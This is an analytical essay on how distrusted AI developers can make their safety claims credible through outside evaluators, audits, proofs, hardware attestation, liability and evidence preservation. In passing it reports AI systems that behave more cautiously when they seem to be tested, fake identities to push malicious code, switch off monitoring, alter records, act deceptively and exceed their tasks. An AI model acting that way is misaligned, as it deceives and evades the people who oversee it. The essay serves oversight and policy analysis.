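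Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since such information would be valuable to rivals and possibly dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That limits how far a company can mislead readers through redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's account of what it saw.

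Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. How much companies redact may depend on the subject, though, because details of how a company speeds up its research are more useful to rivals than many details about risk.

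METR also depends on the companies it criticises. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it objects to redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing this was right, but the conflict suggests that few people are qualified to do this work.

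Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with the same kind of access as the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, but fears that they'll befriend the staff and stop criticising. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". So the contact that helps evaluators understand a company may also make them more lenient.

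Even an honest developer and a tough assessor can get a false result if the model behaves differently for testers. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer show this, which makes the problem harder to detect.

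Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels and believe that auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an outside evaluation can reduce the need to trust the developer but can't remove it.

### When people stop trusting the assessor

Readers who can't see an assessor's evidence rely on the assessor's reputation, which can fail too. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. If investors concluded that Andersen's other audits were also poor, shares in its other clients should have fallen.

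They did fall. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found a statistically significant drop over the next three days, and a larger one among clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. The average loss was about $37.1 million per client, so for 284 clients the total came to

284 × $37.1 million ≈ $10.5 billion

Chaney and Philipich also looked for an effect from the fees Andersen earned from its clients for non-audit work, which might have compromised its independence, but they couldn't show one.

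Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, argue that other news explains the fall. Oil prices dropped sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other four big firms. Together, these caused larger losses for Andersen's clients, especially those of its Houston office. There was also little sign of a loss of reputation on two other dates in the Enron scandal.

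The reply seriously weakens the original finding. An oil shock would be expected to do the most damage in Houston, so the bigger fall there is no longer good evidence that investors doubted the people who audited Enron. Another study, *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that the market reacted badly to Andersen's clients when prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002. By then Andersen's survival was in doubt, so investors may have worried about the cost and disruption of changing auditors rather than the quality of past audits.

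The Andersen studies therefore don't settle how far distrust of an assessor spreads to the companies it has assessed. If it does spread, AI companies would have reason to worry, because they rely on the same few assessors. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A serious error in its methods could cast doubt on its findings about all five, just as one misunderstanding with Irregular affected tests at several developers.

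### Government tests

Government testers don't usually need an AI company's business, and some governments can force a company to cooperate. Government testers can also find problems that wouldn't appear in the developer's own records. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an Anthropic account summarised by Bot Mutiny. The institute says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

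The institute has reported embarrassing behaviour before, so a favourable result from it should carry more weight. European aviation regulators gained credibility in a similar way when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

But governments have interests of their own. European bank supervisors had reasons to avoid embarrassing their national banks, and in June 2026 the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards and negotiated its return. The public learned from Anthropic that the testers' opinion was favourable. A foreign customer might reasonably want a second government with different interests to agree, though two governments using the same flawed test could make the same mistake.

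### What employees say, and what their silence means

Employees can describe things that no outsider would think to look for, such as a warning that managers ignored. They may lie or misunderstand what they saw. But someone who accuses an employer usually has something to lose, so accusations deserve more weight than praise from an employee who owns shares in the company.

In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and didn't explain further.

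Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether the punishment was fair.

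The dismissals may have weakened later evidence whoever was right. The researchers fear that what OpenAI said about the firings has discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose ten employees would know if a safety claim were false, and each would speak up with probability 30%. The chance that all ten keep quiet about a false claim is

0.7^10 ≈ 3%

so if nobody complains, belief in the claim should rise from 77% to about 99%. If fear cuts each person's chance of speaking to 5%, all ten will keep quiet 60% of the time, and their silence will raise belief only to 85%. This assumes that they decide independently and never complain about a true claim. A developer with nothing to hide therefore loses evidence in its favour when its staff become afraid to speak.

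### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Its validity doesn't depend on whether the author is honest, or even human. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

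The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically turned these tests into exact statements about what the programs would do. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make them fail. Ordinary testing can't try every such input. Even an eight-byte input has 2^64 possible values, and trying a million per second would take almost 600,000 years. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

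The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but anyone can check them with Rocq, a program that rejects invalid steps. A customer who thinks Anthropic is dishonest and Claude unreliable can still rerun the check and get the same answer. The customer must still trust Rocq, but many people outside Anthropic use it and would have reason to report a fault.

Someone still has to read the statement Claude proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own model of the program and its own specification, the exact list of what the program must do. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that this work needs experts, but the point is correct. They were discussing a different exercise, in which Claude translated a program into a formal language and found real bugs.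 A proof about such a translation may not hold for the original program.

The library project reduced that problem by working on compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. But it used code for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops have, so the proofs don't automatically apply to the version on a customer's machine. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or send private data to the wrong person.

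Proofs are most promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that contains it or the program that checks its permissions. A proof that a sandbox has no memory errors would rule out one way to escape, but an agent could still escape using a stolen password. Proving that the model itself behaves safely is much harder, because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of, for example, helping someone build a weapon.

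### Attestations from hardware

When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, readers had to trust that OpenAI would give customers the same version. Hardware attestation could in principle let customers check this themselves. A chip computes a short code from the software loaded on it and signs the code with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the code with the one the assessor recorded. If the codes match, the server has loaded the software that the assessor tested.

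Checking an attestation takes little effort, and the developer can't pass the check just by making a false statement. But the check is reliable only if the secret key stays secret. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections on widely used chips and, in some cases, forge attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise to protect against attackers who can open the machine.

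This weakness matters less to a customer renting a server from a cloud company they trust, but it matters a lot when the distrusted developer, or a company that depends on it, controls the building that houses the server. The customer then needs inspections, tamper-evident seals or an independent data centre, all of which cost much more than checking a signature.

Even a genuine attestation establishes only which software the machine loaded, not whether the model is safe. Its main use is to help apply other evidence to the product customers use, for instance by showing that the product runs the same software that an outside evaluation or a proof covered.

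### Actions that cost the developer something

A company can also provide evidence by giving something up. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

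OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a bad test result could stop it from selling a model, because a developer that ran safety tests only for show would have little reason to give up a release. Outsiders could also see that the model had not appeared, but they could confirm almost nothing about the company's pause in training in August.

But they couldn't confirm the reason. A company might give the same explanation for a model that was merely disappointing, although admitting to deception would be an odd way to protect its image. It is also unclear how much the company lost by skipping the model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news, so if it was already well advanced by then, the loss may have been fairly small.

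OpenAI's decision to shelve one model also does not make its next model safe. A customer might reasonably trust OpenAI's release decisions more but its training methods less, because those methods had just produced a model that OpenAI considered unfit to sell.

Spending on safety is even harder to observe. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore also have to take Anthropic's spending on safety on trust, though dropping the check doesn't show that the division was embarrassing.

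### Money at risk

A developer can also promise to pay if a claim proves false. In the running example, a reliable developer's claims are false 1% of the time and a careless developer's 30% of the time. Suppose each could earn $500,000 from a contract, and the customer asks for $5 million if a particular safety claim turns out to be false. The promise would cost them, on average,

reliable developer: 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

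careless developer: 0.30 × $5 million = $1.5 million

Only the reliable developer would still make a profit, so willingness to sign is evidence of reliability. If every careless developer refused, the customer's belief in the claim would rise to 99% without anyone inspecting the model. With a payout of only $1 million, the careless developer would expect to pay $300,000 and could still sign at a profit. The low limits on liability in many AI contracts therefore make a developer's promise weaker evidence, as well as leaving customers with losses.

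Requiring assessors to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays for harm caused by their mistakes, could also give insurers a reason to examine the assessors' methods. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that professional bodies require this insurance once the market is mature enough to offer it. Such cover may be hard to get, though, because insurers are moving to exclude AI risks.

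A promise to pay if a safety claim proves false is good evidence only if the developer knows how reliable its safeguards are. A careless company that believes its filters work will make that promise as readily as a careful one, as Anthropic might have done during the eleven months when it hadn't noticed the gap. The customer must also be able to prove in court that the claim was false, possibly using logs that the developer controls. A company close to bankruptcy can promise any amount, so the promise is worth more if the developer has already put the money in an account it can't touch.

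## How to prepare credible evidence before an incident

Tests by outsiders, proofs and money held in escrow can all support a distrusted developer's claims. Customers and officials can rarely arrange them in the week after an incident, so somebody has to pay for the preparation while nothing seems to be wrong.

### Why calm years leave too few assessors

*Are There Too Many Safe Securities?* (Hanson and Sunderam, 2012) explains why buyers of securitised bonds are often unprepared for a crisis. To judge such a bond, an investment fund needs records of how past loans performed, software that simulates future payments, and trained analysts. These are expensive to acquire and earn little while most bonds are too safe to need analysis.

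In their model, investors must decide whether to build this capacity before they know if times will be good or bad. In good times, the firms that sell pools of loans issue mostly very safe debt, because investors who can analyse the pools would take a share of the profit. Few investors therefore learn to analyse them. When bad times come, the investors who didn't learn stop buying because they fear being sold the worst loans. The others keep buying, but there are too few of them, so even worthwhile loans go unfunded.

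Loan sellers would gain if more investors had the skills, but if one seller paid to encourage such investors, they might fund its rivals in the crisis. Sellers also can't credibly promise to issue riskier debt in good times, because safe debt will be cheaper for them then. Hanson and Sunderam suggest that regulators limit safe debt in good times, so that skilled investors can earn a living.

The same problem could arise with AI assessors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team able to assess developers costs $1 million a year and takes too long to assemble after an incident. A crisis comes one year in ten. Each team can then clear one sound product that customers would otherwise abandon. This is worth $30 million to the customers, but the team can charge only $8 million. Its expected income from crises is

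0.1 × $8 million = $0.8 million a year

so it needs another $0.2 million a year from calm times. If everyone together spends $2 million on assessments in each calm year, that averages $1.8 million a year, enough to support nine teams. Spending $4 million would support 18. The nine extra teams would cost $9 million a year and save customers $27 million a year on average. But a customer who helped pay for them might find them all busy with other products when the crisis came.

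The suggested remedy doesn't carry over directly, since nobody wants developers to make less reliable safety claims so that assessors have more to check. A closer equivalent is to require some paid checking in years without incidents. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules.

There is some evidence that demand for assurance is weak. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees at a Glasgow workshop, which the non-profit Partnership on AI helped run, named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Pratt blames unclear regulation, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of both the risks and what assessors can offer. Customers ask least often for monitoring after release, which is when they depend on the product. But many attendees work on assurance and would benefit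 from more demand, so the 52% is weaker evidence than a survey of buyers would be.

Donations and grants, which Hanson and Sunderam's investors don't have, can fill part of the gap. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. But new money doesn't immediately produce experienced investigators.

### What each level of audit could establish

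In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. The costs and dates are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | Already |
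| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing power; past incidents; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including training data and the models' inner workings | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
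| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. A level 3 auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, provided the monitoring worked. Level 4 is meant to hold even if the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision it being used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

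SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers on and off, looks like level 1. METR's autumn study at Anthropic came closer to level 2 in its length and staff interviews, but Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power.

Level 3 isn't feasible yet, partly because auditors would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically hard. They would also need to examine valuable models without being able to leak them, and without the company watching their tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in live use. Level 4 adds checks on the chips themselves and several independent audit teams that use different tools. Even the 2027 dates assume that large investments begin soon.

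The level that would satisfy a suspicious customer depends on what the customer suspects. If they suspect carelessness, level 2 may be enough, since it is designed to detect sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. Level 2 might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers if auditors had sampled the right traffic.

If the customer thinks the developer is lying, levels 1 and 2 are little help, because auditors at those levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 3 is designed to catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. Level 3 assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could switch monitoring off shows that monitoring can fail even if every employee is honest. Level 4 is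 meant to withstand determined cheating. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is available yet, so a developer accused of deception in December 2026 can't disprove the accusation with an audit alone.

### Seven things to have ready

Developers can reduce later suspicion by giving up control of some evidence while people still trust them. The arrangements in the table combine proposals by METR and by Brundage and colleagues with lessons from the earlier cases.

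| What to prepare | Who should hold it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of records | An outside custodian | Little for hashes; strong security for full copies |
| Models involved in incidents | The developer, without the power to delete them alone | Guarding them |
| Standing access | At least two named assessors | Staff time; $1 million or more for each level 2 audit |
| Redaction rules | Developer and assessor, with an outside referee | Lawyers' time and some loss of control |
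| Independent funding | A fund that developers don't run | About $5 million a year for five level 2 audits |
| Assessors on call | An accrediting body | Pay for training and drills |
| Limits on reliance | Each customer or insurer | Extra review and lost use after an incident |

#### Records and models

As an inexpensive first step, the developer could borrow a technique from certificate logs and send an outside custodian a hash of its new records every hour. The hash would expose any later change to those records while revealing almost nothing about their contents.

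A hash can't restore a deleted record or show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it. The custodian needs full copies of the most important records, such as test transcripts and monitoring alerts. The developer could encrypt them and split the key among itself, the custodian and a regulator, so that any two could open the files. The custodian and regulator could then open them for an investigation even if the developer refused, but the custodian couldn't read trade secrets alone.

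Developers have to store copies of their records elsewhere quickly, before the originals can be altered. OpenAI copied its agents' message board a day after the agents gained the ability to edit it. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence. Records can also be useful long after the event. Anthropic discovered its first three break-ins by searching stored transcripts, which it could not have done if it routinely deleted them.

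Investigators also need the models. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

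An investigation would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It would then look for the cause, such as a particular stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded this behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only the symptom.

To answer these questions, researchers would rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. To investigate further, they could retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappeared, but this method, called ablation, could need a lot of computing power. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic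 facts sooner.

Much of this is impossible if the developer has deleted the model, its training data or the test environment. Storage is a small part of the cost. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Guarding the model is harder, because a thief would get a dangerous model without its safeguards.

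When OpenAI encrypted its research model in July, it protected the public but kept the investigators from running the model. A better rule would require the developer to keep the model locked by default but let named investigators run it on isolated machines. The developer wouldn't have to do this for every minor case. METR's spring risk report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, so a sensible rule might require developers to log all such incidents but preserve the full set of materials only when an agent breaks into an outside system or tampers with records.

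#### Access and redactions

An assessor already embedded in a company can start work on the day of an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Tests just before release also don't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the attack did involve an unreleased model.

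Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

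OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Neither arrangement is worth much after an incident if the developer can end it then. The contract could guarantee access for at least six months after any serious incident and require either side to announce an early end. By contrast, METR says that in its spring risk assessment it offered the four companies a "silent exit option" to maintain good working relationships. Readers can learn little from a company's good result if another company with a bad one could have quietly left.

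Redaction rules improved during 2026 but still leave the developer with a lot of power. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under an older contract and said they expected different terms in future. For the study published in November, METR could say where redactions mattered, but some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Agreeing in advance on the acceptable reasons for redaction would help. A contract could allow redactions for personal data, security risks and named kinds of trade secret, but not to avoid embarrassment. A referee with permission to read the full text could settle disputes within a week. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the unredacted report. The developer could also agree to release most of the redacted material after a year or two, when it would be less useful to rivals.

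#### Funding and trained people

METR refuses payment for all its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs companies' permission to do its work unless they let people download their models. METR has evaluated several of DeepSeek's downloadable models without the company's involvement.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose which assessor examines each company. Price wouldn't be the main obstacle. At $1 million each, annual level 2 audits of five developers would cost $5 million a year, and METR's recent $71 million in commitments would cover about 14 years of them if METR spent the money on nothing else. The estimate is a minimum, but even several times that amount would be small for companies of this size.

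People who can investigate an incident are scarcer. A developer, its assessors and a regulator could rehearse once a year with records from an invented incident. They would learn how long it takes to get passwords, find the right logs and understand the company's jargon. If METR's investigators had rehearsed with OpenAI, they might have known whom to ask about an agent's name that confused them. An accrediting body could keep a list of trained people, including some from outside AI companies' usual circles, and check them for conflicts of interest in advance.

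#### Limits that tighten in steps

A company that uses a coding agent could also prepare by writing down what it will do if the agent's developer has a serious incident, much as browser makers plan how to withdraw trust from certificate issuers.

| What the customer learns | What the agent may do | What loosens the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Change live code; staff review one change in 20 | – |
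| A serious incident in another of the developer's products | The same, with one change in ten reviewed and no new permissions | Evidence that the products don't share the fault |
| No clear cause after two weeks, or a shared fault | Work only on a test copy | An outside assessor's report |
| Harm from this product, or evidence that the developer hid an incident | Nothing; staff cancel its passwords | A new assessment of the current version |

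The numbers are examples, and a hospital would want stricter ones than a games studio. Setting them in advance helps customers avoid panicking, or doing nothing because the decision is awkward. It also gives the developer a list of the evidence it will need.

If all customers write the same list, thousands of them could move their agents to test copies on the same day. The developer could then lose so much revenue that it had less to spend on finding the fault, and replacement suppliers might not be able to handle the demand. Different companies should therefore choose different waiting periods, and the early steps should be small. Customers should also respond less severely to incidents the developer reports promptly than to those outsiders discover, so that developers still have an incentive to report.

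### Secrecy, security, cost and capture

One obvious objection is that outsiders could leak valuable or dangerous information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. These precedents are a good answer for ordinary trade secrets, but leaking a method for speeding up AI research could do more damage.

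Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. For instance, a company can report good scores on alignment tests even though training may only have taught its models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants the underlying evidence to be public so that other researchers can debate it.

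Her objection is strong where the auditor has to make a judgement, such as how likely a model is to deceive people. It matters less for factual questions, such as whether a filter was running in March or whether a log has changed, because an auditor can answer those without a mature science of AI risk. Publishing the cut material after a delay would partly meet the objection, but the field moves so fast that evidence about a model may come out after everyone has stopped using it.

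Every outside copy is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security.

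Keeping assessors on the developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk, but it lets the developer see what the assessors are examining. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe, because a company that sees the tests could train its models to pass them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the most dangerous material, such as the models, at the company and to keep the assessors' notes and tests elsewhere.

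The cost of a level 2 audit might be trivial for OpenAI but ruinous for a startup, which would entrench the big companies, as NTIA feared licensing would. Requiring level 1 of everyone and level 2 only of the most advanced developers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, largely avoids this. Audits also cause delay, particularly if a company has to hold back a release while assessors finish.

The hardest problem is that assessors may become too friendly with the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. He thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step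 aside.

METR has supplied more evidence for this criticism. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in its spring report because it needs good relations with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were openly critical. But knowing that wording may have been softened doesn't enable readers to correct for it.

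Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fails on Gyges's point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Longer contracts, independent funding and waiting periods before assessors can take jobs at the companies would help. A second assessor with different funders and friends would also help, although few people have the right skills. Gyges's criticism is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but removing its staff from Anthropic would leave outsiders knowing less.

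### Which of these the law secures

Companies can make most of these arrangements voluntarily, but a developer in trouble has the strongest reason to abandon them. As of December 2026, the law requires only parts of the list.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check some of the claims. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, so the state has a record of some incidents that is separate from the company's. A developer that redacts a required document must explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require developers to get an outside audit or to keep a model that has misbehaved.

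The incident rule is also narrow. As passed, it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so it might not have qualified. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Laws like these would secure some records and reports, but not standing access or independent funding.

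When it was introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed instead that state-approved private bodies certify developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court. This would create the steady demand for assessors that Hanson and Sunderam's theory calls for. But if developers could choose their certifier, they might choose a lenient one.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to get access. Its right to evaluate models with the help of independent experts would secure that access and provide some of the assessors. But it can't examine a model or log that no longer exists, and its powers over models that escape during testing are uncertain.

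According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge suggests standing access for these evaluators but leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they carry it out. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, even though they fall short of Altman's promise.

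Brundage and colleagues would add a non-profit standards body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron's collapse. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. It could also secure trained assessors and set common redaction rules, and it might run the fund that pays for audits. But it could do little about auditors who had come to favour the developers if its own staff came from the same small group of people. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

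Preserving evidence remains the largest gap. The 15 state attorneys general did not tell OpenAI to keep its records until August, after agents had altered some of them. A law requiring companies to send copies of their records elsewhere as soon as they create them would have applied in June, when the first agents were using the message board.
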